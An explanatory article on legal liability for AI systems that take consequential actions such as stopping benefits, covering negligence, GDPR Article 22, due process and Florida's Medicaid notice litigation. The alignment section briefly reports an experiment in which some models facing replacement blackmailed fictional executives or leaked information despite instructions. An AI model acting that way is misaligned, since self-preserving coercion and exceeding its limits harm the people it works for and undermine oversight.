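# Legal liability for AI systems authorised to take consequential actions

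## What does it mean to authorise an AI system to act?

Legal liability for AI systems is the set of rules on who is legally responsible when such a system causes harm or breaks the law. It matters more now because organisations let these systems act on their own conclusions, for example by stopping a welfare payment, refusing an insurance claim, rejecting a job applicant, sending an alert to investigators or deleting data. No single American statute covers all of this, so lawyers rely on constitutional limits on government, statutes on particular activities, and the older law of contracts and civil wrongs. The law in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia sometimes differs.

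To authorise an AI system is to give it the practical power to act, whether or not anyone had the legal right to do so. The deployer is the agency or company that authorises the system. The supplier is whoever builds or sells the model or the software around it, while "model developer" refers only to whoever makes the model itself.

### Outputs and actions

An AI system's output is information. A consequential action is an act by the system that changes someone's legal or practical position, such as cancelling a payment. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, uses the OECD's definition of AI, which lists "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" together as outputs. This is a sensible way to describe software, but it does not separate a suggestion on a caseworker's screen from a cancelled payment.

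*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) gives the example of a system that can only write a holiday itinerary and an "agentic" one that can also make the bookings, which spends the traveller's money and commits them to a contract with an airline. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that engineers enable a language model to act by connecting it to "action" modules, software that uses the model's text to run a search, change a file or send a message. Much of the power to act therefore comes from outside the model, through the connections and passwords that the deployer supplies, so the same model can be limited to giving advice in one office and able to cut off payments in another.

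Many actions are trivial. Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI, which Raji and Bashir quote, lists searching the web and creating files as examples of what agents do, and neither usually changes anyone's position. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for reforming the law of civil wrongs, counts an act as high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, is financially material or has legal consequences. It would require the agent to describe any such act and get a person's confirmation first. On this view, a single permission prompt at setup does little once an agent has begun acting over time. That worry applies with some force to a large organisation, which may turn an agent on once and then have thousands of actions follow.

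Authority can also spread further than the deployer knows. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent can create other agents to do parts of its task, and that nobody has to register them or record the legal authority under which each one acts.

### A welfare agency and three powers

Suppose a state welfare agency pays a monthly benefit to people on low incomes. It buys an AI system that reads the wage records employers file with the state and looks for recipients who seem to earn too much to qualify. The agency can give the system any of three powers.

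An organisation can let the system advise. The system adds a note to the file, and a caseworker decides what to do about it. This still raises legal questions about whether the records are accurate, whether the system flags one racial group more than another, and whether the caseworker made a decision or simply accepted the advice. Courts and regulators have tests for when advice amounts to a decision.

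An agency can let the system alert the fraud unit. The recipient keeps her money, but her name goes to an investigator. The earlier questions still apply, along with new ones. Is a machine's alert enough to justify an investigation, or a search? Who is liable if the alert is false? Is anyone liable if the system could have reported a real fraud but didn't?

Alternatively, the agency can let the system stop the payment. The recipient may then miss her rent before anyone has looked at her file. She can ask whether the state owed her notice and a chance to object first, whether the official with the power to end benefits may delegate it to software, and who will compensate her for her loss. The agency will want to know whether it can recover that compensation from the supplier.

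The model, the wage records and the mistaken inference could be identical in all three versions, with only the permissions differing. The Law Commission gives a similar example of a system that processes welfare applications, and identifies the same two dangers, unlawful denial of benefits and false claims of fraud. It leaves open how much human oversight would be enough.

### Nobody can sue the system

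A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties. Human beings and corporations qualify. AI systems do not in the United States or England, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. Mukherjee and Chang write that an AI system is property under American law. They compare harm caused by an AI system to harm caused by an animal, for which the injured person sues the owner or keeper.

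Several state legislatures have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI systems. The Utah Legislature (2024) barred every governmental entity in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence. Idaho and North Dakota had already passed similar laws. In April 2026, Tennessee excluded artificial intelligence, algorithms and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in its state code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. These statutes change little for now, since AI systems already had no legal rights or duties. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood later.

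That commentary argues against the bans. It suggests that an advanced agent with its own property might obey the law for fear of losing it, and that a victim might otherwise struggle to find a human at fault. The Law Commission lists similar advantages, but also the serious drawback that developers could use the system as a "liability shield". For the welfare recipient, the drawback seems to outweigh the advantages, because a right to sue the software is worth something only if the software has money, which somebody would have to provide.

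So every duty falls on a person or organisation. In the welfare case, that might be the agency as deployer, the official who approved the system, the caseworker who used it, the company that sold it or the developer of the underlying model. The Law Commission adds firms that prepare training data and firms that adapt a general model to a specialised task, and acknowledges that it is currently unclear what duty each of them owes. Those responsible also encounter the consequences late. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes the responsible person as liable for the agent's acts but "absent when it acts".

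### Three sources of duty

The first source is the constitution, which in the United States mostly binds government. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take life, liberty or property without due process of law, meaning fair procedure, or to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. But the Supreme Court has said that it "erects no shield against merely private conduct, however discriminatory or wrongful" (quoted in Justia's *Equal Protection of The Laws*). Lawyers call this limit the state action requirement. The encyclopedia-style entry *State Action Doctrine* notes one exception, the Thirteenth Amendment, which outlaws slavery even when private parties practise it.

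Open Casebook's *The State Action Doctrine* describes state action as a gate. If the conduct is not the government's, a court does not consider whether the procedure was fair. The casebook ties this requirement to section 1983, the federal statute under which people sue over violations of their constitutional rights. Section 1983 makes liable a "person" who acts "under color of" state law, and conduct that counts as state action will usually meet the "under color of" requirement too. A claimant therefore cannot sue the AI system itself and must find a defendant who counts as a "person".

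A state agency that stops a benefit easily meets the test for constitutional protections to apply. A private insurer that runs the same model to refuse a claim ordinarily does not, so its customer has to rely on other law. Cases are harder when a private contractor runs the system on the agency's behalf. Britain has no equivalent test based on a single written constitution, but its courts do review public decisions. Under the common law rules that the Law Commission summarises, a public authority must follow the right procedure, avoid bias, weigh relevant considerations and ignore irrelevant ones.

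Statutes are the second source. A legislature can impose duties on public bodies, private firms or both, and can tie those duties to an activity, such as lending or hiring, or to a type of technology. The EU's AI Act ties them to technology and sets different duties for different kinds of AI system.

Private law, the third source, governs what people and organisations owe one another. It includes contract, where the parties choose most of their duties, and tort, the law of civil wrongs, where they do not.

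### Negligence, strict liability and vicarious liability

Negligence is the tort that comes up most often in writing about AI. A claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused her harm (causation), and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates (damage).

A benefit recipient might sue in negligence because the system confused her with someone of the same name and stopped her payment. The public body may not owe her a duty of care, because courts are often wary of imposing one on public bodies. If it does, it might have breached that duty by giving the system the power to stop payments without testing for mistaken identity. She must also show that she would have kept her benefit but for the breach, which she cannot do if a careful caseworker would have stopped it anyway on the same record. Her loss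 may also be hard to recover, because courts compensate purely financial loss less readily than physical injury.

Causation also requires foreseeability, and writers disagree on how much of a problem AI poses for it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) treats it as a real obstacle to suing users, since an agent may take hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. The Law Commission is less worried. It imagines a thoroughly tested household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. Anyone who puts a robot in a home with a baby can foresee that it might hurt the baby. A small risk can still be foreseeable, and the claimant need not show that anyone could have foreseen the exact mechanism. The claim may still fail, because defendants who took all reasonable precautions have breached no duty. The Law Commission's view seems stronger, because a general danger can be foreseeable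 even when its details are unpredictable. Most of the dispute will then be about what reasonable care required.

Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The standard example is liability for defective products, where the claimant has to prove a defect and the harm it caused. American law has not settled whether an AI system is a product, a service or something else.

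Under vicarious liability, one person is liable for a wrong that another commits while acting for them, as an employer is for an employee. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) leans towards treating an AI system like the employee, because the usual test is control over how the work is done, and a deployer that can configure, constrain and shut down an agent probably has that control. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, took the opposite view in its non-binding July 2026 statement on English law, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. As the law firm Stevens & Bolton summarises it, nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does because the system is not a legal person. This is logical, since vicarious liability depends on someone else's wrong and a machine that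 owes no duties cannot commit one. An employer can still be liable for a human employee who set the system up carelessly. But if the Taskforce is right, the claimant has to find a careless person or organisation, and she may not be able to.

Sources disagree about how often a claimant will fail. Mukherjee and Chang fear an "accountability chasm". In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates further agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. The instruction was too general to make the user liable, and the agents cannot be defendants. According to the trade publication SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce thinks existing doctrines can largely cope. The welfare case is easier than the market report in at least one respect, because the agency chose to let its system stop payments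 and the system did so, whereas nobody told the reporting system to copy anything.

### Alignment, and what brings a duty into play

Alignment is how reliably a model pursues the aims and respects the limits that people intended for it. The Law Commission describes alignment failures in a 2025 experiment by the AI company Anthropic, which gave 16 models access to email inside a simulated company. When the simulated company planned to replace them or changed its goals, some models blackmailed fictional executives or leaked information to competitors, even after being told not to.

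An aligned AI system can still be inaccurate or act unlawfully. A perfectly aligned model that reads an incorrect wage record will reach a wrong conclusion. If the agency tells it to stop payments without warning, it may do so even though the agency had no right to give that instruction. Some definitions of alignment, such as the one in the Law Commission's version of the "alignment problem", include compliance with law, which makes a well-aligned system sound safer for its deployer than the narrower definition would.

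Distinguishing a duty's trigger, content and breach helps show where alignment might matter in a legal dispute. The trigger is the fact that brings the duty into play, the content is what the duty requires, and breach is the failure to do it. Section 20 of the Children Act 1989, an English statute the Law Commission discusses, requires a local authority to house a child in need in its area who requires accommodation. The trigger includes the fact that the person is a child, the content is to provide accommodation, and an authority that turns the child away is in breach. If the authority uses an AI system to estimate ages and the system mistakes a 16-year-old boy for an adult, the authority still owes him the duty, because it arose when he, as a child, needed somewhere to live, however well the system behaved.

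Negligence can be broken down in the same way. The duty arises from the relationship between the parties and the foreseeable risk of harm. It requires reasonable care, and careless conduct breaches it. Evidence that a deployer chose a reliable model and tested its limits could help show that the deployer took care. The same evidence would be irrelevant to an argument over state action, where the court asks whether the government stopped the payment.

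## When does an AI output count as a decision?

Many legal duties begin only when somebody decides something about a person. A welfare agency whose software adds a note to a recipient's file may owe her nothing yet, but if it stops her payment, it probably owes her an explanation and a way to object. This gives deployers a reason to call an output "advice" and to say that an employee made the final choice. That is often accurate, but sometimes the employee did little more than approve the output. Under EU law, whether an output is a decision depends largely on how much it affects the outcome in practice, while under UK law it depends largely on what the human contributed. An Australian court has held that there is no decision without a human mental process.

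### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions whether or not the person invokes it. A deployer may still automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

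The word "solely" seems to let deployers avoid the rule by putting a person at the end of the process. SCHUFA, the German credit agency in the case, made a similar argument to a woman who had been refused a loan after it gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

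The Court disagreed and held that producing the score was itself an automated decision. Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness, and SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated. The score also met the effects condition because it played a "determining role" in lending. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The loan officer's involvement at the bank made no difference, because SCHUFA had already made the relevant decision.

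The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the bank, which generally did not have one, but not from SCHUFA, which did.

The ruling's reach is less clear. The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behaved (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court did not set a percentage for how often a bank must follow the score, and a bank that regularly lent to people with poor scores would have a good argument that it treated the score as advice. The ruling also concerned two separate companies. If a welfare agency buys a fraud score from a supplier and stops payments to nearly everyone who scores badly, the case closely resembles SCHUFA, and the supplier may itself be making automated decisions. If the agency produces the score itself, it holds all the information, and the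 gap in legal protection that worried the Court mostly disappears. But the benefit recipient is in the same position either way, so a court would have good reason to treat the two cases alike.

The duty does not usually fall on a supplier that never dealt with the applicant, although in *Mobley v. Workday* an American court also let job applicants sue a software supplier directly.

The EU may soon loosen Article 22, which the European Commission has proposed amending as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early text from the Council, where the member states negotiate, because it seemed to drop this change. The Council of the EU's later draft from May, *Digital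 Omnibus* (2026), kept the Article 22 right but relaxed the contract exception. According to its preamble, a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a human could have taken the decision.

The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), and Parliament should settle its own in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), so Article 22 still applies unamended. The May draft would have made automation easier to justify, but it kept the words "based solely on automated processing", which suggests that the SCHUFA ruling on what counts as a decision would still apply.

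### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, subject to Parliament's approval.

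The Act also changes the rules for solely automated decisions, a change that Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A deployer can now automate most significant decisions if it informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data, so an agency that automates disability benefit decisions faces a stricter rule than one that works only from wage records.

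The Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that, outside those sensitive categories, people would lose their right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. This is a fair description, because a welfare recipient can still get a human to look at her case, but perhaps only after the money has stopped. But a deployer that may lawfully automate has less reason to pretend that a human decided, although pretending could still help it avoid the new safeguards, which apply only to solely automated decisions.

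The Act's test for human involvement is much weaker for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". If an officer could have rejected an output but never looked at it, the decision would not count as entirely automated under this test. It probably would under the general test, which requires actual involvement.

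How much human involvement is enough remains open. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by the London local government technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, concludes that a token check is not enough and that a competent person has to consider the case properly and in good time. On 31 March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator published draft guidance, according to Stevens & Bolton. American states are developing their own thresholds, such as Colorado's "materially influence" and similar wording in California.

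### Hard cases from Australia and the United States

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the taxpayer wanted a computer-generated letter to count as a decision. Mr Pintarich owed the Australian tax office a large sum, including interest. An officer entered details into a template system, which generated a letter stating that the office would accept about A$839,000, including interest, if paid by a set date. Mr Pintarich paid that amount, but the tax office then told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed further interest.

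Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office, holding that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but no officer had concluded that the tax office should forgive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, reasoning that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with technology because agencies already make complex decisions without any human mental process. He also thought an agency should not be able to disown a letter that any reasonable recipient would have understood as its decision.

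The majority's result is defensible if the case is about a clerical mistake, since an officer was involved but had not decided what the letter implied. It works badly as a general rule for automation. If software stops a benefit and no official has thought about the recipient, she may have no "decision" to challenge. The absence of human thought triggers Article 22 in Europe, but in *Pintarich* it left the taxpayer with nothing to enforce. Some Australian statutes, including social security law, avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the official's own. Without such a provision, Justice Kerr's view seems better.

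In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a human judge undoubtedly made the decision. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may consider the score as one factor, but may not use it to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long. The court also required that judges receive written warnings about the tool, including that its developer keeps the weighting of factors secret and that some studies have questioned whether it rates minority offenders too harshly.

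The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may well have been right, but nobody could check, because a judge can sincerely list several other reasons and still have been influenced by the number. Trade secrecy made this worse, because Loomis could not argue that the tool had given too much weight to something irrelevant. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) calls this use of trade secrecy "information insulation". Under the approach in SCHUFA, a court would want to know how often judges depart from the score, but the decision in *Loomis* did not depend on any such evidence.

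The American health insurer Cigna is a more extreme example. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna used a system called PxDx to find claims where the treatment was not on its list of approved treatments for the diagnosis, and doctors then signed off the refusals in batches. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

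Cigna responded that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that does not use AI, and that it applies to routine claims after treatment. But whether the software counts as AI has little to do with whether a doctor made the decision. On the reported figures, the doctors' involvement would almost certainly fail the UK's general test. It could pass the test for the intelligence services, because each doctor had an opportunity to say no.

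### How people respond to a machine's recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. It matters here because the "one factor" approach in *Loomis* works only if people can give a recommendation limited weight.

Experiments suggest that people find it difficult to judge independently of an AI system's recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with a simulated AI system that had no racial preference, participants selected candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Some followed its recommendations even when they thought they were poor. An employer whose staff behaved this way could truthfully report that a human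 chose every candidate, even though the software's bias had affected the choices.

Training may not be enough either. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Half received sound recommendations from a language model, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. The study was small and used written cases, and doctors might be more careful or more rushed with real patients.

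Some evidence counts against the idea that people defer more to machines than to human experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than they followed the same advice from a human expert. This doesn't show that human review is reliable, because someone who defers too readily to an expert can defer just as readily to software, which can give the same bad advice in thousands of cases.

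People can also catch errors in real work. Pennsylvania's Allegheny County uses a risk score to help staff decide which reports of child mistreatment to investigate, and for a time a fault caused the system to show some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. These workers had other information about the family and a real choice to make, while Cigna's doctors apparently did not use either or did not have time to.

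### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information that did not come from the system. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) gives the example of tools that estimate when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital. These tools rarely have data on whether anyone can help the patient at home. A reviewer who sees only the same data will miss the same problem. In the welfare case, a caseworker who sees only the wage record cannot discover that it belongs to someone else with the same name.

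The time available for each review is easier to measure. A caseworker with 200 alerts to clear in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which might be enough to confirm an address but not to phone an employer. An agency could reduce the load by reviewing only the outcomes that hurt people. Insurers could similarly use software to approve clear requests automatically so that human reviewers can concentrate on complex cases, according to research summarised by Stanford Health Policy.

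The reviewer also needs to be able to disagree with the system in practice, and formal authority may not be enough. STAT reported in 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm had predicted. Staff could disagree with the algorithm in theory, but doing so regularly would have meant missing their target. Even a little extra work can discourage disagreement. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), an experiment with 2,784 people, found that participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. A form that takes one click to approve and ten minutes to reject is likely to make reviewers accept more errors too.

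One way to test whether an AI output counts as a decision is to measure the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject the output. The finding in SCHUFA that banks refused loans "in almost all cases" after a poor score was a rough version of this measure. In Poland, software once sorted unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get, and job centre staff changed the category in fewer than one case in a hundred. Researchers there linked this to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the software was objective.

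A low override rate proves little by itself, because reviewers should rarely override a system that is rarely wrong. An agency has to compare the rate with an independent estimate of the system's errors. Suppose its software recommends stopping 1,000 payments, and an audit finds that 100 of those recommendations were wrong. If caseworkers rejected only ten, they missed at least 90 errors. A high rate can also be misleading, because reviewers may be rejecting correct recommendations. An agency can check for both problems by secretly mixing test cases with known answers into the queue, then counting how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct recommendations they reject.

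Appeals are a further, imperfect check. Stanford Health Policy reports that even before AI, 82% of appeals against refusals of advance approval succeeded in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public health insurance for older people. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the error rate for all refusals is likely lower. In most cases that rate is unknown, because insurers have not published the data needed to calculate it.

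## What must a government do before an automated system stops a benefit?

In the United States, the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments require federal and state agencies to provide due process, which usually means explaining a decision to end a benefit and hearing the recipient's side. If the recipient needs the benefit to live on, the agency generally has to do both before the money stops. The Supreme Court set out these rules in the 1970s, and judges apply them to software much as they would to a caseworker. The recipient can object without first proving that the agency's software makes mistakes.

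### When due process applies

A court first asks whether the person has a protected interest. A benefit counts as property if the law entitles the person to it. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that hoping for a benefit is not enough. A statute creates an entitlement if it requires the state to pay every household below an income limit, but not if it lets officials give or withhold the grant as they please. People who already receive a benefit are in the strongest position. The Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have a protected interest, although many lower courts have said they do.

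The government must also have deprived her of that interest, as it plainly does when it stops or cuts her payment. A note on her file is not a deprivation, and even a false alert to the fraud unit probably isn't one by itself. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the police sent shopkeepers a flyer naming a man as an active shoplifter, and the Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone did not trigger due process protections.

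The right to an individual hearing has an exception for changes that apply to everyone. When Congress made food stamps slightly less generous for people with earnings, the Supreme Court held in *Atkins v. Parker* (1985) that recipients had no right to individual hearings about the change, because the legislative process had given them all the process they were due. They could still object if the agency got the facts of their own case wrong. Software can make this distinction harder to draw, because an agency can cut thousands of people's benefits at once by changing one formula. The agency may call that a policy change when it is using the formula to make a separate finding about each person.

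Once a court finds a deprivation, it has to decide how much procedure the government owed.

### Goldberg, Mathews and the price of a safeguard

*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City residents who lost their welfare payments. The city let them object in writing beforehand and offered a full hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the hearing came too late, because a person wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while she waits, and looking for food and rent money makes it harder to fight the decision. Before stopping payments, the city had to give her timely notice with detailed reasons, then a hearing at which she could speak, present evidence and question the witnesses against her. She could bring a lawyer, though the city didn't have to pay for one. The decision-maker had to be impartial, rely only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, and give reasons.

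Six years later, the Court declined to extend this to disability benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's payments after reading medical reports and his written reply. It would give him a full hearing only later. The Court upheld the procedure, and its opinion contains the test that American judges still use. They weigh three factors:

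- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce an error, and how much additional safeguards would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost on all three factors. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so the Court assumed that most recipients had other means of support. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure. The Court also thought medical reports were more reliable than the evidence in a typical welfare case, which often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth, and that hearings for everyone would be expensive.

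Courts do not decide these cases by calculation, so the following example is only an illustration. Suppose that 8% of a state's benefit terminations are wrong and that each wrongful termination costs the recipient $4,000. A safeguard, such as a phone call to the employer, would cost $60 a case and reduce the error rate to 3%. It would therefore prevent an average loss of (0.08 − 0.03) × $4,000 = $200 a case, more than three times its cost. Over 1,000 cases, the state would spend $60,000 and spare 50 people a combined loss of $200,000.

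The system's accuracy matters under the second factor. If the software were wrong in only 2% of cases and the phone call cut that to 1%, the call would cost $60 and prevent $40 of loss. On these figures, a safeguard has to reduce the error rate by at least 1.5 percentage points to pay for itself. An agency with accurate software can therefore argue that it owes people fewer extra checks.

A government can't abolish notice and hearings altogether by arguing that its system rarely makes mistakes. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the agency to stop disability payments without a full hearing first, but Eldridge still had a chance to see the agency's reasons and reply before his payments stopped, and a right to a full hearing afterwards. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the Court held that the right to fair procedure does not depend on whether the person would have won. An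 error rate of 2%, for example, also doesn't identify the people the agency has wronged. They may be the only ones who know about the errors, and if they can't object, the agency has one less way of checking that figure.

The calculation leaves a lot out. It ignores payments to ineligible people while they wait for a hearing, which are a cost of the safeguard. It also treats every wrongful termination as equally harmful, although one person may borrow from a relative and another may miss medical treatment.

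### Florida's Medicaid notices

In *Chianne D. v. Harris*, the state could not, or at least did not, tell people why the software had classified them as ineligible. It dated from 1991 and applied fixed rules, with no AI, but any automated system can have the same problem.

Medicaid is the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which the states run with federal money. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress paid the states extra to keep people enrolled. After this ended in March 2023, Florida spent the following year rechecking the eligibility of more than four million people. Those who lost coverage because of their income received a letter generated by the state's computers.

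The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026) describe a system in which a caseworker checked a household's information and entered whatever was missing. The program worked out whose income counted for each person, added it up and compared it with the limit for that person's category, such as children or pregnant women. If the income was too high, the program tested the person for a different scheme, which covers people only in months when their medical costs reach a set amount. In doing so, it deleted the calculation that had just ended the person's ordinary Medicaid, though it kept the underlying data. A caseworker then approved the closure, and an overnight process assembled the letter.

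So nobody had saved the calculation by the time the letter went out. The system was also easy to feed with bad information. One wage database showed gross pay, without the pretax deductions that the state was supposed to subtract, and until December 2023 the application form did not ask about them. A caseworker could also enter the wrong pay period. Someone who earns $800 a fortnight would seem to earn twice as much if the caseworker recorded it as weekly pay. (Australia's Robodebt scheme, which averaged annual income across fortnights, went wrong in a related way.)

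Recipients could have caught many of these mistakes if the letters had given the state's figures. But *Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026) points out that the letters did not mention household size or the income calculation. Avery and her colleagues work for the National Health Law Program, one of the two organisations that brought the case. They also describe letters that used the same heading, "Medicaid", for several categories of coverage. Kimber Taylor's letter gave no reason for ending coverage for her and her newborn son. Both were still eligible whatever their income, because Florida guarantees coverage for a period after birth. Taylor didn't know this, and believed the state's call centre when it told her she earned too much.

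Florida argued that due process does not require a letter to recite individual facts or explain the law. According to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Chianne D. Fact Sheet* (2026), the state said that the public is presumed to know the law and that recipients could ask the call centre or a local office for anything else. This argument has some merit, since a letter can't answer every question, but the evidence about the call centre badly weakened it. The centre blocked 54% of incoming calls, and callers who got through often waited more than an hour. The court held that the state could not make recipients obtain adequate notice for themselves.

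The state also argued that the plaintiffs had shown only four wrongful terminations among four million cases. This argument is weak because the four mothers who testified were not a sample of those cases. Finding four errors among people who had lawyers is very weak evidence of how many there were among everybody else, and it doesn't prove that the rate was high either. Judge Marcia Morales Howard instead relied on detailed testimony about how the process worked and concluded that it carried a significant risk of error throughout.

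She heard six days of trial in July and August 2024 and issued a 273-page decision on 6 January 2026. The plaintiffs had dropped a separate claim under the Medicaid statute, so the ruling rests only on the Constitution. She found that the letters "border on the incomprehensible" and said her decision was long because the letters were confusing, not because the legal question was close.

Judge Howard's order barred Florida from ending anyone's family Medicaid over income until its letters stated clearly whose coverage was ending and why. Each letter must give the household size and income that the state used, the person's category, and the reason for any change of category. Florida objected that recipients already knew their own category. Judge Howard replied that a recipient may know which category she belongs in without knowing which one the state has put her in. If the system wrongly moves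 a new mother out of the postpartum group, a letter that gives only her income as the reason won't show her the mistake.

Because Florida's old software apparently did not save the income limit it had applied, the district court's order also allowed the state to link to a table of limits instead. But the limits in the table had to include the allowances that Florida normally subtracts from income in separate steps, so that a reader could compare income directly with the limit. A state witness could not think of any reason why Florida hadn't always presented the limits that way.

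The plaintiffs asked the court to restore coverage for everyone in the class, about 500,000 people. Judge Howard refused because many of them were ineligible. Instead, she ordered the state to send class members corrected letters and let them ask for a hearing. Anyone who asked in time would have their coverage restored until their hearing was decided, a rule that federal Medicaid regulations take from *Goldberg*. If the state missed the deadline for someone's letter, it had to restore that person's coverage until it sent one.

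Florida asked the Eleventh Circuit to suspend the order. Its *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (2026) emphasised that the state had used the same mainframe to decide eligibility and produce its notices for 35 years. That shows officials were familiar with the notices, but it does little to show that recipients could understand them. The state had also known of criticisms since at least 2018. The court refused and gave Florida until 1 May to send the corrected letters or restore coverage, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* (2026).

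The state had long told the court that fixing the letters would be difficult and costly. But by 1 May it had sent about a million corrected ones, according to the Florida Trib's *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices* (2026), though to far fewer people, because households often received duplicates. This weakens the state's claim but doesn't quite refute it, because sending a single batch of letters is easier than permanently rewriting several connected systems, which the state estimated would take four to six months. Still, a repair of that length is a modest burden under *Mathews*, because the state pays for it once and benefits from it in every later case. If the repair cost $5 million, for example, and the state later sent 500,000 termination letters, the cost would be $10 a letter.

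On 4 November 2026, the Eleventh Circuit affirmed the ruling and left the permanent injunction in place (National Health Law Program, *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*). The three judges, too, found the letters confusing, and had repeatedly questioned the state's lawyers about them in August (Venkatasubban, 2026, *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional*). The decision binds federal trial courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

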